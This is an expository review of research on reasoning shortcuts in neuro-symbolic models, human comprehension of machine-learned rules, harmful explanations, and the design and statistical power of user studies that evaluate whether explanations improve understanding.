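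Early experiments showed how much the remedies depend on the task. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on the XOR of three bits, and every model that fitted the outputs well had learned a shortcut. When they made the models process each bit separately, none had. Separate processing does not rule out shortcuts with two bits, because inverting both leaves their XOR unchanged, whereas inverting all three changes it. In another experiment, they trained models on only three pairs of handwritten digits. One system, DeepProbLog, had a concept F1 of 0% after learning to add the digits and 38% after learning to multiply them, but nearly 100% after learning both.

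Concept labels alone were less reliable. In a third task from 2023, each training pair contained either two even or two odd digits. Labels for some concepts left DeepProbLog's concept F1 at 0.1%. It rose to 88% when the researchers also rewarded the model for using the full range of digits, and to 96% when the model also had to reconstruct the image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) needed far fewer labels in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*. Their models recognise a concept by comparing the input with labelled examples of that concept. One example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes.

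Real photographs are harder. In the 2023 study, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on images from car cameras from 39% to 61%, but lowered its F1 for driving decisions from 71% to 68%. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, none of the strategies tried on these images, including the comparison with labelled examples, removes every shortcut. Large pretrained models could supply the labels more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

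A team without concept labels can train several models and compare their concepts. If the models give equally good outputs but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts don't rule out a shortcut, because the models may all have learned the same one.

### The rsbench benchmark

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected tasks with known shortcuts into a benchmark called rsbench, which includes arithmetic with handwritten digits, logic puzzles and driving scenes. For most tasks, a generator lets researchers choose which combinations of concepts appear in training and testing. Another tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. For the XOR of three bits, it counted 24 with complete training data and 192 with a single training example.

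The benchmark scores the outputs and the concepts separately, and also measures concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of possible concept combinations and p is the number that the model ever predicts. A model that reduces the four XOR combinations to two has a collapse of .50. The inverted model still uses all four, so its collapse is 0 and the metric misses the shortcut.

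For the driving scenes, Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the models with the ambulance rules. The table gives F1 scores from 2024.

| Model | Driving decisions | Concepts | Decisions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | .80 | .49 | .62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | .82 | .46 | .72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | .60 | .61 | .45 |
| Ordinary neural network | .93 | .44 | .47 |
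| CLIP | .90 | .43 | .81 |

The first two models contain the traffic rules, but their concepts were hardly better than those of the ordinary network. This comparison is rough because the researchers had to extract the concepts of the ordinary network and CLIP with a separate method, which can add noise. The concept bottleneck model, helped by about 700 labelled examples, had the best concepts but made the worst decisions under the new rules. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its poor decisions under the normal rules to a final layer too simple for the task. Since good concepts don't guarantee good decisions, a team needs to report the quality of both.

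### Large models and unfamiliar concepts

None of these tests involves the person who will read the explanation. The bird photographs in Parisini and colleagues' experiments have 112 labelled attributes and belong to 200 species, so a model that connects every attribute to every species has 22,400 weights in its final layer. Even if each attribute were accurate and free of leakage, nobody could keep the whole calculation in mind.

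The concepts can also be unfamiliar to readers, as a gene ontology term would be to most patients. Concept accuracy does not measure this, because it compares the model only with the annotations. Testing whether readers can use the concepts to predict the model's next output requires an experiment with people.

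## Testing whether people can use what the machine learned

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, each more demanding than the last. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its rules to people, who must then do better than they would after studying only the training data. Testing for this requires an experiment with people.

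Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues published experiments testing the ultra-strong criterion in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They knew of no earlier documented attempt to test it, and they attribute this to the lack of a measurable definition of comprehension.

They work in inductive logic programming, or ILP, where a program learns logical rules from examples and prior knowledge. The prior knowledge might be a list of who is whose father or mother, and the examples might be pairs of people who are or aren't grandparent and grandchild. The program searches for rules that, together with the prior knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For example, it might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. These rules are the entire model, so they cannot misrepresent it, and researchers only have to test whether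 people can use them.

### A definition that includes the reader

Muggleton and colleagues based their measure of comprehensibility on reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. The comprehensibility C(S, P) of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly, use it from memory to classify new, randomly chosen cases. Like conditional mutual information, comprehensibility depends on who the reader is, but it comes from people's actual answers and doesn't assume that they reason perfectly.

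The same program can be easier for some groups of people to understand than for others. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students with strong training in logic correctly answered every question about four programs. A larger group with less training made many more mistakes on the same programs.

Several further definitions help to explain such differences:

- Inspection time is how long people study the program, on average, before they apply it.
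- A predicate, which is a named property or relation such as "father", is public for a population if everyone in it already knows the predicate. Otherwise it is private.
- Predicate recognition is the share of people who give the correct public name to a predicate that they see under a private name.
- Textual complexity is the number of times that predicates, functions and variables occur in the program.

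The framework accounts for the user's background knowledge by distinguishing public from private predicates. In the hospital's rule about warfarin, "NSAID" is public for pharmacists and private for patients. The distinction is crude, because a term that 99 out of 100 pharmacists know still counts as private. Predicate recognition is more informative because it can take any value between 0 and 1.

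Recognition matters because ILP programs can invent predicates. A program given only "father" and "mother" may define a relation that covers both, with an arbitrary name such as p1. A reader who notices that p1 means "parent" can then reason about families instead of symbols.

### Familiar names and an intermediate concept

The first experiment tested whether names and invented predicates affect comprehension. Muggleton and colleagues analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The students saw a family tree and rules for four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each relation was called p, and the students answered seven questions about it, such as whether p holds between two particular people.

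Some students saw familiar names, such as "father" and "mother" for the relations and "Jake" and "Alice" for the people. Others saw q1 and q2 for the relations and pairs of letters for the people. Students who saw familiar names scored higher on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (p = .03), though great-grandparent was close (p = .069). Students could also tell from the familiar names that the rules were about families, so part of the benefit may come from knowing the subject and not just the words.

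Students also had to suggest a meaningful name for p. The table compares the scores (out of 7) of students who named it correctly with those of students who named it incorrectly. It also gives each program's textual complexity, calculated from the published rules, with and without the intermediate concept "parent".

| Relation | Complexity without "parent" | Complexity with "parent" | Score if named correctly | Score if named incorrectly |
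|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

People who could name a relation scored significantly higher in all four cases. Students who are good at logic would probably do better at both tasks, so this doesn't prove that finding the name helped them. Muggleton and colleagues asked some students to name the relation before answering the questions and others to name it afterwards. Asking for the name first gave no general advantage, which is evidence against a simple causal effect, although being asked for a name doesn't ensure that people find the right one.

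The intermediate concept helped only sometimes. The clearest sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, where "parent" cuts the complexity by three quarters. This appeared only among students who saw unfamiliar names and answered the questions before naming the relation, and it wasn't significant (p = .09). Ancestor was the hardest relation, although its rules are much shorter than those for great-grandparent without "parent". Its definition is recursive (it refers to itself), and a count of symbols doesn't capture that difficulty. Ancestor also came last for every student, so fatigue may have lowered the scores.

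Slower students tended to score lower, with a correlation of −.38. Time therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores, too little for timing students to replace asking them questions. The experiment departed from the definition of comprehensibility because students saw the program again on the page after the one where they first studied it. The scores may therefore reflect how well students can follow a rule in front of them more than what they remember.

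### Before and after seeing the rules

Muggleton and colleagues define two more quantities for the ultra-strong criterion. Unaided comprehension, C(S, E), is people's accuracy on new cases after they study the training examples E. Machine-aided comprehension, C(S, M(E)), is their accuracy after they study the program M(E) that the machine learned from those examples. A learner is ultra-strong if machine-aided comprehension is higher than unaided comprehension.

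The second experiment disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry, so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about families. The 43 students, who had a good background in Prolog, saw observations about two invented reactions, q1 and q2, and a few pairs of substances, each labelled with whether a heat-releasing chain of reactions led from one to the other. An ILP system called Metagol learned four correct rules from the same information.

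One group of 22 students first tried to work out the rules themselves and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, saw the rules and answered only the second set of questions.

| Group | Score before seeing the rules | Score after seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to work out the rules first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
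| Did an unrelated task first | Not tested | 4.33 |

Only one student found the correct rules, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. For the rest of the first group, accuracy rose from .25 to .75. Part of this rise could come from practice, since these students had already spent time on the problem. The second group reached .62 without that practice, which isn't significantly different from .75 (p = .119). Muggleton and colleagues conclude that Metagol met the ultra-strong criterion, which no one had demonstrated before.

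That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but the size of the improvement is misleading. Five of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four, so guessing every answer would give an average score of 3 out of 7. The students scored only 1.76 before seeing the rules, presumably because many of them chose the "don't know" option. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer. The second group's advantage is 1.33 points when measured against guessing, instead of 2.57.

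Neither experiment shows what prior knowledge contributed. The first changed the names people saw, and the second compared people with and without the rules. To measure that contribution, a researcher would have to give people rules from two learners that differ only in their prior knowledge.

### When an explanation does harm

A later study by some of the same researchers came closer to this comparison, and also found that correct explanations can make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect as

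explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the explained examples − accuracy after studying the examples alone.

An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. In the chemistry experiment, the effect would be .62 − .25 = .37 if we compare the group that saw only the rules with the other group's unaided scores.

To predict the sign of the effect, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is on how much people can learn. Learning a set of rules is treated as a search through all the sets that one could write with the available concepts, and the largest search that a group can manage is

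B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n).

Here m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of predicates, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules everyone in the group can understand. The formula counts the possible sets of n rules, since each rule uses one of m templates and has up to 1 + j places, each filled with one of p predicates. The window predicts that explaining the machine's rules will do harm if they come from a larger space than B.

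The second limit is on how much work people must do to apply the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate this work, which they call cognitive cost, by counting the symbols in everything a computer evaluates when it runs the rules. In noughts and crosses, for example, a board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Finding one legal move takes 34 symbols: 12 to ask for a possible move from that board, 21 to write down the move with the old and new boards, and 1 to record success. If the explained rules have a cognitive cost at least as high as that of a solution built from the fewest basic concepts, the window predicts no benefit.

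### What one extra concept changes

Ai and colleagues compare two ILP systems that learn to win at noughts and crosses. The first, MIGO, starts with two concepts, one for making a legal move and one for recognising a win. The second, MIPlain, also has number_of_pairs, which counts the lines where a player has two marks and the third square is empty. The developers chose to supply this extra concept as prior knowledge.

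To find a win in two moves, a player using MIGO's rules has to consider the opponent's replies. The player needs a move after which the opponent can't win immediately and has no reply that prevents a win on the next turn. With MIPlain's rule, the player only needs a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, which they can check on the new board without imagining any replies. MIPlain's rules therefore have a lower cognitive cost than MIGO's for wins in two or three moves. For a win in one move, the two systems have the same rule and the same cognitive cost.

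This is one of the few cases where researchers have calculated how a specific piece of prior knowledge changes the effort needed to use a learned rule. But the calculation only counts symbols, and nobody tested whether people find MIPlain's rules easier. All the explanations in the experiments came from MIPlain, and every participant learned about pairs beforehand, whether or not they received explanations. The experiments can therefore show how explanations affect people who already know the concept, but not whether giving the machine that concept makes its rules easier to use.

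That test would be fairly simple. If both groups study the same examples, the unaided accuracy is the same for both and cancels out:

gain from the extra concept = accuracy with MIPlain's explanations − accuracy with MIGO's explanations.

Both groups would still need to learn about pairs, or the first group would have an advantage unrelated to the rules. The explanations would also need to be written in the same style and with a similar level of detail.

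### The Island Game

Three trials with noughts and crosses found no consistent effect of explanations. The participants were undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

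Participants chose the best move in 15 positions: five that could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised by choosing between two moves and learning which was correct. Half also received an explanation in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. Finally, everyone chose the best move in 15 more positions, which were rotated or mirrored versions of the first ones.

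Of 90 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Ai and colleagues analysed 58 whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

| Winning in | Rules to learn | Cost compared with MIGO | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | The same | No significant effect |
| Two moves | 2 | Lower | Beneficial (p = .028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Lower | Harmful (p = .005) |

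The results fit the window. The rule saves no effort for wins in one move. For wins in two moves, it saves effort and there is little to learn. It would also save effort for wins in three moves, but Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of it and then played worse than before.

The results apply only to people of middling ability because participants were selected by their initial scores, but this selection doesn't favour either group. With three types of position to test, the usual correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about .017. The beneficial effect doesn't meet that threshold, though the harmful one does. A second sample, of students in Bamberg, was too small to help, as its analysis included only nine people, two of them without explanations.

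The limit on learning is also only partly a prediction, because Ai and colleagues estimated one of its terms from the same experiment. They set m at 4, p at 2 and j at 2, so B equals 32ⁿ and depends only on n, the number of rules that people can understand. They estimated n from the participants' written descriptions of their own strategies. It was two for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for the students, which gives limits of about a thousand and a million possible sets of rules. Seven rules would give about 34 billion. The result for three moves is therefore consistent with the limit, but Ai and colleagues didn't test the limit on new people.

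A three-move win is also harder to play than a two-move win, so the length of the explanation isn't the only difference. A better test would give one group a long explanation and another group a short explanation of the same positions. The general finding that a correct explanation can do harm still matters, because a faithfulness score wouldn't reveal it.

### The order of lessons

If seven rules are too many to learn at once, it may help to teach some of them first. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. An ILP system needs five rules to describe merge sort from scratch, but only three if it has already learned to merge. The researchers expected people to benefit from learning to merge first, too.

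Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a virtual balance to compare two at a time. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Half of each group received explanations of merging based on the machine's rules. The sorting score was the rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one, because marking answers only as right or wrong would lose a lot of information. For example, placing six fruits in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scores .66.

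The analysis again included only people with average results on an initial test, this time of general reasoning (79 of the 124 recruited). People who first learned to merge were significantly better at sorting (p = .001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

Ai and colleagues had predicted no benefit from the explanations of merging, because the machine's rules take as much effort to apply as the basic solution. They count the result as confirmation, but a study with about 40 people in each group could easily miss a moderate benefit. The effect of order may also have another cause. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned to sort first had a lesson on merging between the sorting lesson and the test. Some of them may have forgotten more, and the researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

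The explanations may have changed how people sorted. The researchers compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of known sorting algorithms. Among people who learned to merge first, those with explanations moved towards quicksort, another efficient method. Seven of the 20 used it at least once in training, and 13 did in the test. Those without explanations moved towards merge sort, which 2 used in training and 9 in the test. The groups were small and the researchers checked 24 algorithms, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

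### Explanations written with language models

In the earlier studies, researchers turned the learned rules into readable explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Several language models then described the learned programs, combined the descriptions into an explanation and scored the results. The researchers checked the highest-scoring explanations for errors, then chose from them.

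The strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. Each answer's score was its expected reduction in uncertainty divided by the largest expected reduction available. If any of eight parts might be faulty, a test that separates them into four and four provides 1 bit of information. A test that separates one part from the other seven provides .54 bits, so choosing it would earn .54 of a point. This scoring gives partial credit to people who roughly understand the strategy.

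The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also received the explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All trained on circuits and were then tested on circuits and on two similar problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

The researchers' preregistered main analysis found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = .32), pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41). They then looked at subgroups and found that, among the 56 people who performed best initially, the experts' explanations gave better results on circuits than examples alone (p = .046) or the language models' explanations (p = .038). The language models' explanations did no better than examples alone, although language models acting as judges had rated them highly.

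Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to length, since the experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but the evidence is weak. On lists, the experts' explanations helped strong starters who read them for longer, but on pipes they helped those who read quickly, and only on the harder problems. There is no reason to expect these opposite patterns, so they are more likely to be chance findings. The language models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much weaker than today's. Newer ones might write better explanations, but testing this would take another trial.

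### Beyond short rules

The 2025 version of the definition of explanatory effect, by Ai and colleagues, allows any form of explanation, not just logical rules, and any numerical score. A researcher could use it for heatmaps, counterfactuals or a concept bottleneck model, as long as people can study some explained examples and then answer questions about new cases.

The definition scores people against the correct answers to the task, and in these experiments the machine's rules were also correct. Most models make mistakes, so a researcher who wants to know how well people understand a model should instead score their answers against its outputs, as in forward simulation. Scoring them against the correct answers measures whether people learn the task well from the model, which is what Michie wanted.

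Size is a more serious problem. People can study four rules in a few minutes and then apply them from memory, but they can't do this with a neural network. They can only study explanations of a few of its outputs and guess how it behaves on other inputs. Their accuracy will depend on which outputs they saw, so a fair comparison would have to choose these in the same way for every model. Comprehensibility would then depend partly on that choice, whereas for a short program it is a property of the whole program and a group of readers.

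The cognitive window is even harder to extend, because its formulas use counts of rules, templates and predicates, which have no obvious equivalent in a neural network. Even for short rules, no study has estimated the window's limits in one group of people and used them to predict the effect of explanations in another. The broader idea that explanations stop helping when they demand too much of the reader is plausible without the formulas.

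*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the goal of building AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Explanations of such discoveries would raise another problem for the definition, which allows only a "brief study". Even an expert may need weeks to understand a new theory, so a low score after twenty minutes might mean only that the lesson was too short. For complex models, a researcher would need to measure accuracy after several lengths of study and report each score with its study time.

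## Designing a study of whether users understand the model better

A researcher can test people's understanding of a neural network only on a sample of its outputs. Suppose the hospital has built rules about dangerous drug combinations into its warning model and wants to know whether pharmacists now understand the model better. The result will depend on the model, but also on whom the researcher recruits and what the participants have to do.

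### Participants and their own knowledge

The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Many of the human studies that Suh and colleagues read used college students, which is a problem if the intended users are pilots or doctors. Many papers also didn't disclose whether the participants had any connection to the authors, and such a connection could lead participants to judge the method more favorably.

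Real pharmacists, however, can predict many of the warnings from what they know about drugs, even if the explanations are useless.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, work out when this knowledge matters. They sort the measures in 32 earlier papers by whether participants had to understand the right answers to the task, the model's outputs, or the model's errors. They then prove that an explanation computed from the model can help people who know nothing about the subject predict the model's outputs. They also prove that once these people see an output, the explanation can't help them judge whether it is right, because it adds nothing about the task to what the output already tells them. Their example is an alien who has to sort articles by topic without knowing any human language. If a heatmap highlights "basketball", the alien can learn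 that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but can't tell whether that association is correct.

The proofs assume that the explanation comes from the model alone. A method that uses a drug database breaks this assumption, because its explanations also contain facts about drugs. Those facts could help a nurse make better decisions without improving the nurse's understanding of the model. So when the prior knowledge goes into the explanation method, the researcher has to score users' predictions of the model's outputs as well as their decisions.

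Chen and colleagues also tested how people's knowledge affects their response to a model. They asked 242 people to guess from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw a simulated model's prediction and which of the two features had mattered more. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", and these people agreed with 71% of the predictions. Those who saw the real names agreed with only 54%, presumably because the researchers had designed half the predictions to contradict common beliefs about income.

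The explanation had a smaller effect. Before the test, 70 people had said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation fitted too and 84% of the time if it didn't. An explanation didn't fit if, for instance, it gave a young graduate's age as the reason for a high income.

A researcher can measure such beliefs with a few questions beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did, and compare people who know similar amounts. A researcher can also make the knowledge harder to use. In a preliminary study for *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to predict how a model would classify mushrooms, but called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) kept the real labels but chose equal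 numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. Anyone who gave the correct label instead of predicting the model's answer would then score 50%, the same as by guessing. The disadvantage is that this makes a usually accurate model look unreliable in the study.

### An artificial task with a known explanation

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a task that nobody has background knowledge about. They asked 200 people, recruited online and all with at least a bachelor's degree, to predict whether an AI would put a line graph in class A or class B. The study is a good example to follow because the researchers knew exactly how each output was produced and changed only one thing about the explanations.

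Each graph was a random zigzag of 200 points, to which the researchers added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The added feature covered 30 points at a random position. The zigzag had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily tell by eye which one mattered. A heatmap marked the part of the graph on which the AI supposedly relied, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The researchers generated every classification from this rule instead of using a real AI.

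They then varied the correctness, also called faithfulness, of the heatmaps. In one group, the marked region matched the position of the added feature. In the other three, the researchers shifted the region sideways until the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants first made 20 training predictions and learned the AI's classification after each one. They then made 20 test predictions with heatmaps but without feedback, and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

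| Overlap | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would get 10 of the 20 test predictions right on average. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With an overlap of 70% or 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of participants who learned to predict well.

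This task isolates the effect of the explanations, but it can't test prior knowledge because it has no subject matter. As a compromise, the researcher could invent a subject. For example, they could make up some drugs and their interactions, build these rules into one model but not another, and teach them to half of the participants. This would create the four groups needed for a two-by-two design that varies the model's knowledge and the participants' knowledge separately. The researcher would also know exactly what everyone had learned.

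But people who learned ten rules an hour ago may not read explanations the way an experienced pharmacist does. The pharmacist may spot an implausible reason immediately, or may stop reading as soon as a reason looks familiar. An artificial study is better for finding out whether the knowledge has any effect, but the hospital would still need a study with pharmacists before relying on the result.

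### Comparison groups

The ordinary and informed models need separate groups of participants, because people who have learned to predict one will carry their expectations over to the other. The baseline also has to be a serious alternative. Suh and colleagues found studies that compared a new method with obviously worse explanations, such as ones with grammatical errors.

To measure how explanations affect people's understanding of one model, a researcher can test the same people twice. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The explained examples have to be different from the test cases because some explanations reveal the output, such as LIME's, which come with the model's predicted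 probability.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But by then the students had also studied the examples twice and thought about every test case. A second group that repeated the same steps without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

The results were modest. The researchers tried five explanation methods on film reviews and income records. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy by 10 points when students predicted the effect of a change to the input. None of the other 18 comparisons gave a significant result. With 20 comparisons, some of them based on the same answers, one of the two successes could easily be due to chance.

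Bin Rawshan and colleagues mixed cases with and without explanations in their main study of 340 people. Participants learned to predict a model's outputs from a decision tree, a list of weights, or both. On the mushroom cases, they predicted 79% correctly when they could see the tree and 64% when they had to remember it. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A study for a pharmacist who will always have the explanation on screen should keep it visible during the test, while a study of training material should test people from memory.

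The team excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Such checks remove careless participants, but they can also remove people who find the explanations hard to read, and that difficulty is part of what the study should measure. If one type of explanation is harder than the other, the check can also leave one group abler than the other. Baer and colleagues avoided this imbalance by screening people before assigning them to groups.

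### What each outcome can show

A study can score several kinds of answer, and a better score doesn't mean the same thing for each.

| Outcome | Question for the pharmacist | What a better score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model warn about this patient? | The pharmacist can predict the model | Knowing the subject can be enough |
| Effect of a change | Would it still warn without the aspirin? | The pharmacist knows what the output depends on | The score depends on the choice of changes |
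| Finding errors | Is this warning wrong? | The pharmacist knows when to ignore the model | Success also requires knowledge of drugs |
| Decisions | Would you dispense these drugs? | The model and its explanations help in practice | Decisions can improve without any understanding of the model |
| Ratings | How well do you understand the model? | The pharmacist feels informed | The feeling can be mistaken |

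Forward simulation fits the claim that people understand the model better, but people who predict its output correctly may not know the reason for it. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one, such as an overall trend, and two named none. Some of these 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. Asking participants to state the rule in words takes little effort, but someone has to score the answers. In this study, two coders independently scored the answers of all 200 participants and agreed on 173.

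Predicting the effect of a change is often harder. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to reverse the wine model's output by changing one feature, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with the decision tree. The choice of changes also affects the result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer an altered question. GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the alteration added facts to the question, but changed it by only −2 to 1 points when a language model had written the new question. The researcher should therefore choose the changes in advance and use ones that occur in practice, such as stopping a drug.

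Overall accuracy in this study rose only from .614 to .634, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement, but with so few participants the gain could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared forward simulation with actual decisions. A simulated AI classified meals in photographs as high in fat or not. It explained each classification with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's classification. In the other, people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's advice and its explanations.

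| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | .64 | .64 |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy when its explanation was wrong | .40 | .41 |
| Judging the meal: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the meal: accuracy when the AI was right | .78 | .81 |
| Judging the meal: accuracy when the AI was wrong | .63 | .48 |

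People who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredients as an explanation, although the photographs made them better at overruling the AI's mistakes. This is good evidence against choosing explanations by preference. The evidence against forward simulation is weaker, because it is only one difference in accuracy that did not appear in the prediction task. But that difference concerns the AI's mistakes, which matter most in a hospital, so a study there should also test whether pharmacists catch wrong warnings.

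Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal in preferences. People can't predict the AI's decisions without studying its explanations, but they can judge a meal without reading them. In a further study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so think-aloud interviews are better kept separate from the main experiment.

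Ratings were a poor measure of understanding in the other studies too. In Baer and colleagues' study, 40% of people shown heatmaps with 70% overlap said they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to chance on average. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% said so. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and 5 points, so the ratings did not clearly show which explanations helped. Ratings can still show whether people would be willing to use a system.

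### How many people to recruit

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference they can detect with this power is about

(1.645 + 0.842) × SD × √(2/n),

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores within a group. The 1.645 belongs to a one-tailed test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and the 0.842 belongs to 80% power.

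Baer and colleagues had to guess the standard deviation of scores in advance. They assumed scores would spread evenly between .35 and .95, which gives .173 (.60/√12). Under that assumption, they could detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points with 50 people per group. But the standard deviation with fully correct heatmaps turned out to be .237, because some people caught on and others didn't. If both groups varied that much, the smallest difference they could detect with 50 people per group would be 11.8 points, and detecting 8.6 would take 94 per group.

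If all the questions were equally difficult, using 40 test questions instead of 20 would have reduced the standard deviation only from .237 to about .228, because most of the variation was between people. A pilot study gives a better estimate of this variation than an assumption does.

The one-tailed test is also optimistic because it can only detect improvement, and correct explanations made people worse at the Island Game. A two-tailed test can detect a change in either direction, but it needs about 64 people per group to detect the same 8.6 points.

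A two-by-two design needs many more participants if the researcher wants to know whether informing the model helps trained users more than untrained ones. This interaction is the difference between two differences, so its variance is twice that of a single difference with the same number of people per cell. Detecting an interaction of 8.6 points takes 400 people, 100 in each of the four cells, compared with 100 in total for a comparison of two groups.

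Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects themselves. In the invented example with pharmacy students, informing the model added .08 for students who hadn't learned the rules. With a standard deviation of .173, a study could detect this effect with about 58 students per group. Detecting the interaction, which was only .02, would take about 1,850 students per cell, or 7,400 in all. Most teams should plan to estimate the benefit for one kind of user and not try to show that it differs between two.

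### Testing for a difference and for no difference

Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data, so they couldn't choose the most favorable comparison afterwards. They also prepared for finding no significant difference, which can mean that the groups don't differ or that the study was too small to detect a difference. To distinguish between these, they ran two tests on each pair of groups.

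Let d be the mean accuracy with the less correct heatmaps minus the mean accuracy with the more correct ones, and let SE be the standard error of d. The researchers used d/SE to test whether d was below zero. They also ran a non-inferiority test, using (d + .10)/SE, to check whether they could rule out a loss of .10 or more. A loss of .10 means two more mistakes in 20 predictions. In groups of this size, d/SE has to be below about −1.66 to establish a loss, and (d + .10)/SE has to be above about 1.66 to rule out a loss of .10 or more.

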